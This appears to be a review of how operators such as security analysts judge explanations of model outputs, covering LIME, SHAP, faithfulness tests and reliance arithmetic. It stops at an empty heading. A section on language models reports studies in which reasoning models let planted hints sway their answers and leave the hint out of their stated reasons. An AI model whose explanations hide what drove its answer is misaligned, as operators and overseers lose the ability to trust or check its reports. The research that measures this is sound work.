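# Training operators to judge explanations of machine-learning outputs under time pressure

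## Local explanations and the people who must judge them

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave one particular output, rather than how the model behaves in general. Hospitals, security centres and control rooms show these explanations to operators, the people who must act on the output. An operator may have minutes or only seconds to accept the output, reject it or escalate it. An incident analyst may read the same explanation weeks later to reconstruct what the model, the operator and the rest of the system did. Judging an explanation takes skill, and researchers have studied how far people can learn it.

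First-tier analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks, check whether alerts are real, judge how serious they are and escalate the ones that need investigation. For example, a model might flag a line in a server's log showing that someone at the address 192.168.3.45 tried and failed to log in as "admin", a user the server does not recognise. The analyst might have two minutes to judge the alert. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) puts the usual window at one to five minutes.

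Addresses that begin with 192.168 belong to private networks, so the attempt came from inside. It could have come from an intruder who already had a foothold, or from the organisation's own vulnerability scanner, a program that probes machines for weaknesses on a schedule. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave working analysts six real alerts, one of which was set off by a scanner. A harmless cause is more likely than an attack. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement from one large centre in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

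### What the operator sees

An explanation appears beside the alert. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), the source of the log line above, sketches how eight methods would explain that line. Nearly all of them pick out some mix of the failed password, the invalid user, the name "admin" and the address.

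Feature scores from real systems can be hard to interpret. For *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) interviewed ten people who worked in or supported a security centre. They showed them the three top-scoring features behind a neural network's alert: a protocol field reading "ipv6-no" (0.18), a time-to-live value of 254 (0.14) and a TCP window of 0 (0.09). One participant liked seeing features they would never have thought to check, but the group thought these alerts required more knowledge than the familiar rule-based ones, where an analyst can read the rule. Scores can also be negative. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) breaks down the scores for one flagged cloud session, in which a single feature, session length, counted modestly against the alert because it was within the normal range.

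A heat map shows feature attribution as colour on the input. On a medical scan, it highlights the pixels that most influenced the classification. On the log line, it would shade "admin" and the address.

Some systems show similar past examples instead, such as earlier failed logins and what they turned out to be. Eriksson and Grov's interviewees asked for something like this, since comparing a case with a known attack is easier than imagining the attack.

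A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, ideally a small one, that would have produced a different output. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, built a prototype alert screen with a panel of counterfactuals. In one sample entry, the alert would drop in priority if its source address were not on a list of known threats. For some alerts, the user could move sliders to try other values.

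The same prototype offered explanations written by a language model, each two or three sentences long and moving from observation through reasoning to conclusion. Participants read them quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. This result needs confirming, because half of the 24 participants were students and Rajhans works for a security vendor. Such text may only restate feature scores in the analyst's vocabulary, a use that Ndichu and colleagues describe, or it may be a system's account of its own investigation. The second kind will probably become more common, because developers are now testing language-model agents on first-line triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares five designs, each of which starts from one alert and searches the logs for evidence before deciding. Rajhans also counts a bare confidence bar as a style of explanation,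 but it falls outside the definition because it gives a degree of certainty without a reason.

### How LIME and SHAP arrive at their scores

Two methods produce many of the scores that operators see. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the model's insides, only the ability to submit inputs and collect outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The program breaks the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It makes a large number of altered copies with some parts removed at random and runs every copy through the model. Then it fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies that closely resemble the original. In symbols, it looks for the formula g that minimises

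Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original. A cap on the number of parts keeps the formula short enough to read. Its coefficients are the scores. In the paper's illustration a model predicts that a patient has flu: sneezing and headache get positive scores, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one.

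On a 2016 laptop, explaining one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds with 5,000 altered copies of the input, while explaining one output of an image network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear formula that matches the model if it is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who contributed unequally. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payout. The calculation starts from a base value, which is the expected output when nothing is known about the case. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The size of a change can depend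 on which features were revealed earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Most models cannot run with blanks in the input, so the program fills the unrevealed features with typical or randomly drawn values from other data. In a toy example from Eriksson and Grov on network traffic, a random source address lowers the model's score to 0.1, while random values in other fields leave it at 0.6 or 0.7, so the source address must matter a good deal.

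Suppose the model in the opening case uses only two features. A is the unrecognised user name and B is an address that rarely contacts this server. The alert score is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.40 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.90 with both. The features can be revealed in two orders.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
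| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A receives 0.50 and B receives 0.30, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.80 from 0.10 to 0.90. For M features the same calculation is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where φᵢ is the score of feature i, S runs over every set of the other features, and the first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that only this scheme satisfies three conditions at once: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature whose contribution grows or stays the same never loses score. Twenty features already make more than a million combinations, so practical tools estimate the scores.

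The averaging hides an interaction between A and B that an operator might want to know about. Alone, A adds 0.30 and B adds 0.10; the remaining 0.40 appears only when both are present, and SHAP splits it evenly between them. Suppose a second model gives 0.10 with neither feature, 0.60 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone, and 0.90 with both. Its SHAP scores are also 0.50 and 0.30. An analyst who learns that the address is harmless might subtract B's 0.30 from 0.90 and get 0.60, which is correct for the second model, but the first model's score without B is 0.40. If the alert threshold is 0.50, removing B cancels the first model's alert but not the second's, although the two screens looked identical.

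### What the scores do not mean

A high explanation score for a feature shows that the model relied on it, not that the feature caused anything in the world. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These scores described the classifier accurately but were useless as a theory of atheism. Likewise, in the login case, a score of 0.50 for the user name means that the model relied on the name, but it does not show who or what typed it.

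The scores are also not probabilities that the model is right. A's 0.50 does not mean the alert has a 50% chance of being correct, and the total of 0.80 does not mean 80% confidence. Operators can treat even the model's output of 0.90 as a 90% chance of an attack only if someone has checked that about 90% of alerts with that score were attacks.

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) draws a further limit from philosophy. Local explanation methods can describe how a model produced an output, but they do not give good reasons to believe it or act on it. A feature carries a large weight because it helped the model get its training examples right, and people chose those examples, so a justification has to go back to their choices.

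### Who needs an explanation, and for what

McDermid and colleagues list eight classes of people who might want an explanation, from hospital patients to insurers, and six purposes for explanations: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. Four of these classes matter most for comparing the operator's position with everyone else's.

| Person | When | Main purposes | What needs explaining |
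|---|---|---|---|
| Operator ("expert user") | At the moment of decision | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | This output, with some knowledge of the whole model |
| Incident analyst ("accident investigator") | After the incident | Clarity, compliance, improvement | This output and the whole model |
| Person affected, such as a patient | At the moment of decision, or later in a legal dispute | Challenge | This output |
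| Regulator | Before the system goes into use | Confidence, compliance | The whole model |

The operator and the incident analyst may use the same SHAP table to answer different questions. The operator wants to know whether to act on this output now. The analyst already knows the outcome and wants to know what led to it and how to prevent a repeat, which usually means looking at more than the single case.

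McDermid and colleagues based their categories on experience with developers, industry and regulators, and call for empirical study to confirm them. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) later proposed four groups: developers, operators, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions. It describes operators as people who know their own field well but know little about the technology, and it matches counterfactuals to operators and LIME and SHAP to developers and validators. McDermid and colleagues also list counterfactuals, along with models simple enough to read directly, for operators judging a single output. If both schemes are right, many operators are using tools better suited to developers. But neither scheme rests on a test of which format produces better decisions. Many of the analysts Eriksson and Grov interviewed also wanted to know more about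 the model as a whole than SHAP and LIME could offer, although the researchers had assumed they would want its workings hidden. Participants thought the model's past performance was relevant too.

### Four outcomes

However good the explanation, the operator's decision ends in one of four ways, leaving escalation aside.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
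| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Which error is more harmful depends on the output. If the model labels a login an attack, over-reliance leads to an unnecessary investigation, while under-reliance may let an intruder stay. If the model labels the login harmless, over-reliance lets an intruder stay.

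Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It is one cause of over-reliance, but an analyst can also check all the available evidence and still accept a wrong output because that evidence was misleading. The bias can go unnoticed for months, because an analyst who accepts every output looks competent as long as the model is right. A habit of dismissing outputs is just as easy to miss. If one alert in ten thousand is real, an analyst who dismissed them all would be correct 99.99% of the time but would catch no attacks. An assessor therefore learns little about reliance from a single accuracy figure, and has to count the cases where the model was right separately from those where it was wrong.

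The table also omits alerts that nobody decides on. Rastogi and colleagues cite 3,832 alerts a day for the average centre, 62% of which are ignored.

### Understanding an explanation and trusting an output

An analyst could fully understand the scores for the failed login, including what A's 0.50 means and how SHAP computed it, and still not know whether to escalate. That understanding is only about the model. Whether to trust the output also depends on facts about the world, on the explanation's faithfulness (how closely it matches what the model computed), and on its diagnostic value (how much it helps to tell a correct output from a wrong one).

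People easily come to trust an output once they understand its explanation. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24. Participants said they would accept outputs from less accurate models if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, though they might act differently on shift. This preference is still worrying, because an output can be wrong even when its explanation seems relevant.

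People can also make correct decisions without being able to give valid reasons for them. Moosmann and colleagues gave twelve full-time analysts at one European centre six real alerts from their own systems, with about five minutes for each. The analysts classified 60 of 72 correctly, but gave a valid reason for only 22 of those 60. Eleven analysts correctly classified an alert caused by harmless traffic from software developers, but only one could explain why. The alerts came from fixed rules and the analysts saw no model explanations, so the result concerns the analysts' own reasons. Still, it suggests that a correct decision is weak evidence of sound judgement, at least in a small group at a single site.

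The twelve analysts did best on the scanner alert. All of them recognised it as a false alarm, and eight explained why, using the scanner's identifier and the centre's database of its own machines. For the login at 10:41, the equivalent step is to look up 192.168.3.45, because feature scores can't show the machine's role if it was never among the model's inputs.

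## How good an explanation must be before a person can use it

Before a hospital or security centre trains anyone on an explanation tool, it should check whether the tool's explanations are worth using. It can test whether the scores match what the model does, whether they stay stable when nothing relevant changes, whether other methods produce similar explanations, and whether the user can check the explanation against the raw data. All of these tests can mislead. An explanation that passes them all may still not help the user spot a wrong output, because wrong outputs often come with plausible explanations.

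### Removing what the explanation highlights

To test faithfulness, an engineer removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and checks how much the output changes. The two-feature login model gave 0.90 with both the unrecognised user name (A) and the rare address (B), and SHAP scored A at 0.50 and B at 0.30. Removing A lowers the output by 0.70 and removing B lowers it by 0.50, which matches SHAP's ranking. If removing A had barely changed the output, the engineer would have reason to doubt the explanation.

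Deletion and insertion test explanations of image models. Deletion blacks out pixels in order of importance and records how fast the model's probability falls. Insertion starts from a blurred copy and restores the most important pixels first. For tabular data, a common measure is faithfulness correlation. A program picks random groups of features, replaces each group with baseline values, and correlates the group's total importance score with the change in output. A value of 1 means the scores track the changes perfectly.

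Removing one feature at a time can mislead when features are redundant. Suppose another model gives 0.90 if either A or B is present and 0.10 if neither is. When both are present, removing either one alone changes nothing, so an engineer would conclude that neither matters, although SHAP correctly gives them 0.40 each. Removing groups of features avoids this mistake.

The replacement values are a harder problem, because an image with a black patch or a log line with an impossible port number may resemble nothing in the training data. The output may then fall because the input is strange, regardless of what the removed feature contributed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that insert random words into text for a similar reason, and instead compare real cases that differ in one or two features. For the login alert, that would mean finding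 a logged failure from the same address with a user name the server recognises. Rare alerts, which are often the important ones, may have no such match.

### Stability and agreement

Changing the source port from 50112 to 50113 should not reorder the reasons given for a failed-login alert. To test this, the engineer makes small changes to the input that don't affect the model's output and measures how much the explanation's scores change. One common measure, max sensitivity, is the largest change in the scores among nearby inputs.

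An explanation can have low sensitivity without being useful. A tool that returned the same list of features for every alert would be perfectly stable but useless. A method that produces smaller scores will also seem less sensitive unless the engineer first puts all the scores on one scale. Sometimes the explanation should change, because if the model has a sharp threshold near the input, a faithful explanation will shift when the input crosses it.

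Scores can also change between runs on the same input. LIME and many practical versions of SHAP draw random samples, so two runs on one alert can rank the features differently. To measure this, an engineer might run the tool twenty times on the same alert and count how often the top three features stay the same. More samples usually steady the scores but take longer, which matters if the analyst has two minutes. The seed has to vary during the test, because fixing it makes every run identical but no more accurate.

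An engineer can compare two explanation methods by checking whether they rank the same features highest, in the same order and with the same signs, but a disagreement is harder to interpret. For example, a method that removes one login feature at a time gives feature A a score of 0.70 and feature B 0.50, while SHAP gives them 0.50 and 0.30. Neither method is wrong, because they measure different things. Agreement is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since two methods can share an error if they replace missing features with the same unrealistic values. Still, if two reasonable methods rank different features first for an alert, a course should not teach analysts to treat the top feature as the main reason for it.

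### Four methods on one university's alerts

Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, ran several of these tests on data from a working security centre at Tallinn University of Technology. They trained a neural network to sort alerts into important and irrelevant, then explained 2,000 of its outputs with LIME, SHAP and two methods that use the network's internals, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the real input with its activity on a reference input.

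| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Max sensitivity (lower is better) | Overlap with analysts' features (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 0.68 |

DeepLIFT performed best on all three measures and on most of the study's others. This gives a centre with this kind of model a reason to try DeepLIFT first, but the method needs access to the model's internals, so a centre that buys its model as a closed service cannot use it.

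Faithfulness varied widely across alerts. DeepLIFT's had a standard deviation of 0.27. Integrated Gradients' had a standard deviation of 0.38 and a mean of only 0.18, so its scores probably ran opposite to the model's behaviour on many alerts. An operator sees one alert at a time and cannot tell whether its explanation is unfaithful.

Kalakoti and colleagues call the last column reliability, but it measures how far a method's top features overlap with five that the centre's analysts had picked as important, which is closer to plausibility. If the model had learned to rely on irrelevant features, a faithful explanation would have scored badly and a misleading one might have scored well.

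The methods also gave different explanations for the examples of important alerts. SHAP's leading features included the internal and external ports. LIME gave weight to how often the alert's signature fires in a day, and to a label from a clustering program that marks unusual alerts. LIME counted that label towards "important", while DeepLIFT gave it a negative score. Kalakoti and colleagues stress how much the methods had in common with the analysts' list. That is fair for the list as a whole, but an analyst who has to explain one escalation would get different reasons from each method.

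The study's biggest limitation for operators is that its model was rarely wrong. It classified 3,985 of 4,000 test alerts correctly, and at that rate only about eight of the 2,000 explained outputs would have been errors. That is too few to show whether explanations look different when the model makes a mistake.

### Quality scores and human understanding

Engineers would save a great deal of money if good scores on these tests guaranteed that people would understand the model better. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, a study of 166 graduates in information technology and related fields. Each person saw heat maps from LIME, Grad-CAM (which colours the regions that count most towards the chosen class) or Guided Backpropagation (which mostly traces edges). For each of twelve kinds of object, participants looked at three pictures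 with their maps, estimated how often the classifier gets that kind of object right, and predicted whether it would be right on six more pictures.

Guided Backpropagation came first on four of seven mathematical metrics, including deletion, but people did best with Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM group's accuracy estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for the Guided Backpropagation group and 21 for the LIME group. The Grad-CAM group also mispredicted 37% of individual pictures, significantly fewer than the LIME group but not significantly fewer than the Guided Backpropagation group. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ between the three groups, so asking users which map they liked would not have identified the best one either.

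Better scores on some metrics even went with worse estimates of accuracy by users. In the LIME group, this was true of insertion, while better deletion scores went with better estimates, although both metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness. For Grad-CAM and LIME, more stable maps also went with worse estimates. The study used only twelve kinds of object, so the choice of pictures may partly explain these patterns. Kares and colleagues also had no group without maps, so their results cannot show that any map was better than none. Still, a purchaser who chose a tool on its metrics alone would have chosen the wrong one for these users.

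### What language models leave out of their reasons

A written explanation has no scores to remove, so researchers test it by adding a cue to the model's input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes running the model with and without the cue, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue. A faithful explanation mentions the cue if and only if the cue changed the decision. For example, an engineer could add a note to the login alert saying that a colleague had closed the same alert as harmless last week. If the model's verdict changes to "harmless" and its explanation discusses only the time of day, it leaves out the fact the operator most needed, which is that the verdict depended on the note.

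Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models that reason in text before answering. Young added misleading hints, such as a professor's suggested answer or a supposed answer key, and kept the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They did so least often, in 35.5% of cases, when the hint was that the model had previously given a certain answer. In a centre whose alerts include earlier verdicts, a model's explanation may therefore fail to mention that a verdict influenced its answer.

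Operators may see even less than this, because many products show only the final answer and a short justification. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and in neither place in another 11.8%, so about two-thirds of the visible answers left out the hint that had driven them. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, never mentioned the hint in any of 819 visible answers. Keyword searches miss paraphrases, so the true rate of omission may be somewhat lower.

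These percentages are all less reliable than they look, because they depend on how faithfulness is measured. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports acknowledgement rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% from three automatic judges on the same 10,276 cases. For the professor's suggestion, the rate was 97.3% with one judge and 53.9% with another. The lenient judge counted any mention of the hint, while the strict one counted only reasoning that treated the hint as a reason for the answer. One model ranked first under one judge and seventh under another. A buyer comparing two vendors' faithfulness figures should therefore ask whether the same judge produced both.

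*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can be enough to change a language model's output. This is another weakness of the test, because some answers that seem to follow a hint may have changed only because the prompt's wording did. Repeating the questions with a few irrelevant edits would show how often that happens. Planted hints are also unusual in alerts, so the rate of omission in ordinary work could be higher or lower.

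*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more than other models do. Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation of one case helped an observer predict the model's answer on a similar real case, such as a heart patient who differed in one or two details. The explanations helped for all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the observer's mistakes.

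In one study that used language models as observers, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction about a model's behavior. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed. Nobody knows whether a busy analyst would get as much from the explanations as these observers did.

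Better writing does not make an explanation faithful to the model. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models gave more faithful accounts of what would have changed their answers, but one style of prompt made the accounts look more human and less faithful. A more promising approach is to test each claim before anyone reads it. The system in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) turns a draft explanation's claims into experiments on the model and marks those it cannot test as unverified. This takes time and computing power, and its developers have not tried it on people.

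Even if a model always gave its true reasons, the operator would still have to decide whether its answer was right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much written justifications help with that. Nineteen students judged answers to competition maths problems and were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. Each figure rests on about 150 judgements, so the difference is roughly four judgements and may be due to chance, but there was no sign that seeing the working helped.

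Zhu and colleagues then used language models as readers to test many more justifications. The most accurate models tended to produce the justifications that were least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and usefulness fell mostly on wrong answers. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences makes every answer more fluent and so removes the clumsiness that used to reveal mistakes.

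### What an implausible explanation is worth

How much an explanation can help depends on how often it looks bad when the model is wrong, compared with how often it looks bad when the model is right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its explanations look plausible to the operator in 80% of correct cases and 60% of wrong ones. For 1,000 outputs:

| Explanation | Model right | Model wrong | Chance the model is right |
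|---|---|---|---|
| Looks plausible | 720 | 60 | 92% |
| Looks implausible | 180 | 40 | 82% |

An operator who sees an implausible explanation should still think the model is 82% likely to be right. If the operator is right 75% of the time working alone, they should never overrule it. If they replaced the model's answer with their own in all 220 implausible cases, they would get 165 right, compared with the model's 180. Joint accuracy would fall from 90% to 88.5%, even though the model is less accurate when its explanation is implausible.

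Now suppose that only 10% of wrong outputs come with plausible explanations. Of the 270 outputs with implausible explanations, 180 are then correct and 90 are wrong, so the model is right in 67% of these cases. An operator working alone is right more often than that. By overruling the model in these cases, the operator gets about 202 of the 270 right, and joint accuracy rises to about 92%.

The general rule is simplest in odds:

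odds that the model is right, given an implausible explanation = [a / (1 − a)] × [r / w]

Here a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its correct outputs that have implausible explanations, and w is the share for its wrong outputs. When the explanation is implausible, the odds that the model is correct are 9 × (0.2 / 0.4) = 4.5 to 1 in the first example and 9 × (0.2 / 0.9) = 2 to 1 in the second. A person who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, so overruling the model improves accuracy only if implausible explanations are more than three times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones. If r is 20%, more than 60% of the wrong outputs must have implausible explanations.

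The more accurate a model is, the better its explanations must distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones before an operator can use them. If a model were 99% accurate, and its explanations were implausible for every wrong output and for 20% of correct ones, it would still be right in 95% of the cases with implausible explanations. An operator who is right 75% of the time could not improve on that model by overruling it, however well trained they were to spot bad explanations.

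A centre has to measure r and w by showing its own operators past outputs with known answers and recording which explanations they find plausible, because no faithfulness metric measures these rates. It needs many wrong outputs, because an estimate of 60% based on 40 of them has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The centre also needs the model's accuracy for the kind of output on the screen. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack and the model classifies 90% of attacks and 90% of harmless alerts correctly, only about one in 1,100 of its "attack" outputs is right, so accepting all of them would be a poor starting point.

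The calculation assumes that there are two possible answers and that the operator is 75% accurate in every case, whether or not the model is right and whatever the explanation looks like. In practice, an operator's accuracy varies between cases. If an operator knows a lot about the alerts that get implausible explanations and is 90% accurate on them, overruling the model in the first example would raise joint accuracy to almost 92%. The operator could just as easily be less accurate on these alerts, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people. If accuracy on them falls to 60%, overruling the model in the second example lowers joint accuracy to about 88%, so a useful explanation makes the result worse.

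*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a result that does not assume even accuracy. If the model is more accurate than the person, and the final decision follows them whenever they agree, the pair is more accurate than either alone only if more than half of the person's overrides correct a wrong output. In the first example, the operator disagrees with the model in 75 of the implausible cases and is right in 30 of them, or 40%. In the second, the operator is right in 60% of such disagreements.

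The same paper analyses seven sets of decisions by clinicians, who made a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then decided. In four of the seven, the system was more accurate than the clinicians. By the paper's counts, between 39% and 49% of the clinicians' overrides in those four were right, and clinician and system together did not beat the system alone in any of them. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the system before seeing its output, and the two together beat either alone. These figures concern overrides in general rather than explanations, but they suggest that experienced people working with a more accurate system are often right in just under half of their overrides.

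Operators can usually escalate an output, and accuracy is not always the right goal, so an explanation too weak to justify overruling the model can still help operators decide which outputs to send for a second look. Suppose the output is "harmless", a further check would catch any mistake, and a missed attack is ten times as bad as having to do the check. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 10%. In the first example, the chance of error is 18% when the explanation is implausible and just under 8% when it is plausible, so only the outputs with implausible explanations are worth checking.

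### Whether the user can check the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer, and that most research on explanations has pursued the wrong goal. Their best example is a maze. If an AI system reports that there is a way through but gives no explanation, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system draws the route, the user can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking the route is far quicker than solving the maze, so the user can catch mistakes even by a system that is better at mazes than they are.

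Feature scores rarely show whether a model's output is right. Fok and Weld describe a film review that praises the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A model labels it positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may be faithful to the model and are sensible reasons to call a review positive, but they do not show that the label is wrong. The reader has to read the whole review to find that out. The login alert has the same problem if the vulnerability scanner set it off, because a real attack would also produce the failed password and the unknown user name.

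An odd explanation is not much better, because the answer may still be right. A user who correctly distrusts the explanation has to work out the answer from scratch and saves no time.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, explanations helped the person and the AI system together outperform either one alone, and in all five the explanation let people check the answer. In three more, the pair also outperformed either one alone, but did just as well when the person saw only the system's answer and confidence. The other 21 showed no such gain, and nearly all of those used feature scores or heat maps.

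The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results of the experiments. Mazes and trivia questions are also very different from most work in a hospital or security centre. But the pattern is strong, and it fits the calculation, since a person can almost always see when a route drawn through a maze is wrong because it crosses a wall.

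Fok and Weld's conclusion implies that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A model might reach its answer one way and then offer a different argument that the user can check. Fok and Weld accept this for a single decision, but grant that faithful explanations may help people learn a system's strengths over time. An incident analyst could not accept such an explanation, because the analyst needs to know what the model actually did.

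Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation can be useful without being verifiable. They start from an ideal reader who has all the inputs and the model's output and knows how these relate to the truth. A local explanation is calculated from the same inputs and output, so it cannot tell this reader anything new. It can therefore help real people only by helping them use information they already had. It can do that without proving the answer, for example by signalling that the model is unreliable in a particular case and that the user should look harder.

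A reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews found that LIME heat maps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7. Random highlights can't help people verify anything, but they may have made people read more carefully. The same paper's reanalysis of an experiment on judging the tone of product reviews found gains of about zero from every type of explanation, so the effect is unreliable.

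Fok and Weld's account partly allows for this objection. They say checking is a matter of degree and acknowledge that an explanation can expose a fatal flaw, such as by showing that a model diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. That would be useful even though it doesn't reveal the correct diagnosis, so the word "only" is too strong. An explanation needs to look different when the model is wrong, and letting people check the answer is the most dependable way to ensure that.

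Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on how each case turns out. In the first example the best policy is to accept every output, yet by that definition an assessor would record 100 cases of over-reliance in every 1,000. They would instead judge whether the operator relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the model or their own judgment, given what the operator could know at the time. This is fairer to the operator, but it requires someone to have measured how accurate both the operator and the model are.

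If verification helps, a tool can improve by adding evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that neither rewording justifications nor adding well-judged expressions of confidence reliably helped readers catch errors. Two other methods did. For maths, the system pointed out inconsistencies between its answer and other attempts at the same problem. For factual questions, it added the results of an outside fact-check. The login screen would similarly show a line from the centre's inventory that identifies 192.168.3.45 as the vulnerability scanner.

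## How flawed or persuasive explanations change decisions

A model can give a right answer with a wrong explanation, or a wrong answer with an explanation that fits it. Most experiments vary only whether the answer is right, so they can't separate the effects of bad advice and bad explanations. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) varied both in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) They asked 136 people to name the species of bird in twelve photographs. For each one, participants answered alone, then saw a model's answer with an explanation and answered again. The model was right about six of the birds. Three of its right answers and three of its wrong answers came with a correct explanation, and the rest came with a wrong one.

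A screening test divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. About half of each group read a short description, for example of a bird with a yellow belly, black stripes on its breast and a grey head. The others saw the three most similar pictures from the model's training data. Morrison and colleagues counted a description as wrong if it contained an error about the species the model had named, and the pictures as wrong if at least two of the three showed another species.

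| Group and explanation | Correct alone | Correct with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, description | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, similar pictures | 46% | 55% |
| Non-experts, description | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts, similar pictures | 8% | 43% |

The experts and the model did better together than either did alone. The non-experts' accuracy rose from almost zero to near the model's own 50%, about what they would have scored by copying every answer. Wrong explanations lowered their accuracy mainly by leading them to reject correct answers. Non-experts shown similar pictures scored 49% when the pictures were correct and 37% when they were wrong. With descriptions, the drop was smaller, from 49% to 43%.

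The experts had a different problem. When an expert had the right answer and the model then gave a wrong one, the expert kept the right answer 57% of the time if the pictures were wrong, but only 29% of the time if they were correct.

An explanation counted as "correct" if it matched the model's answer, even when that answer misidentified the bird. Three consistent pictures of the wrong species led experts to abandon the right answer. Pictures that didn't match the model's answer could reveal the right one. For example, the model mistook one Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three of its similar pictures were Tennessee Warblers. Descriptions had no comparable effect on experts, perhaps because many were vague enough to fit several species.

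In this experiment, wrong explanations were exactly as common with right answers as with wrong ones, so a wrong explanation did not indicate whether the answer was wrong. The results therefore show how people react to a mismatch, but not whether they should react that way.

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, also report a bird study with 136 participants, and add that people respond differently to the two formats depending on whether they think more in words or in pictures. The two papers probably use the same data, so the second shouldn't count as a replication.

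### What people learn from a wrong explanation

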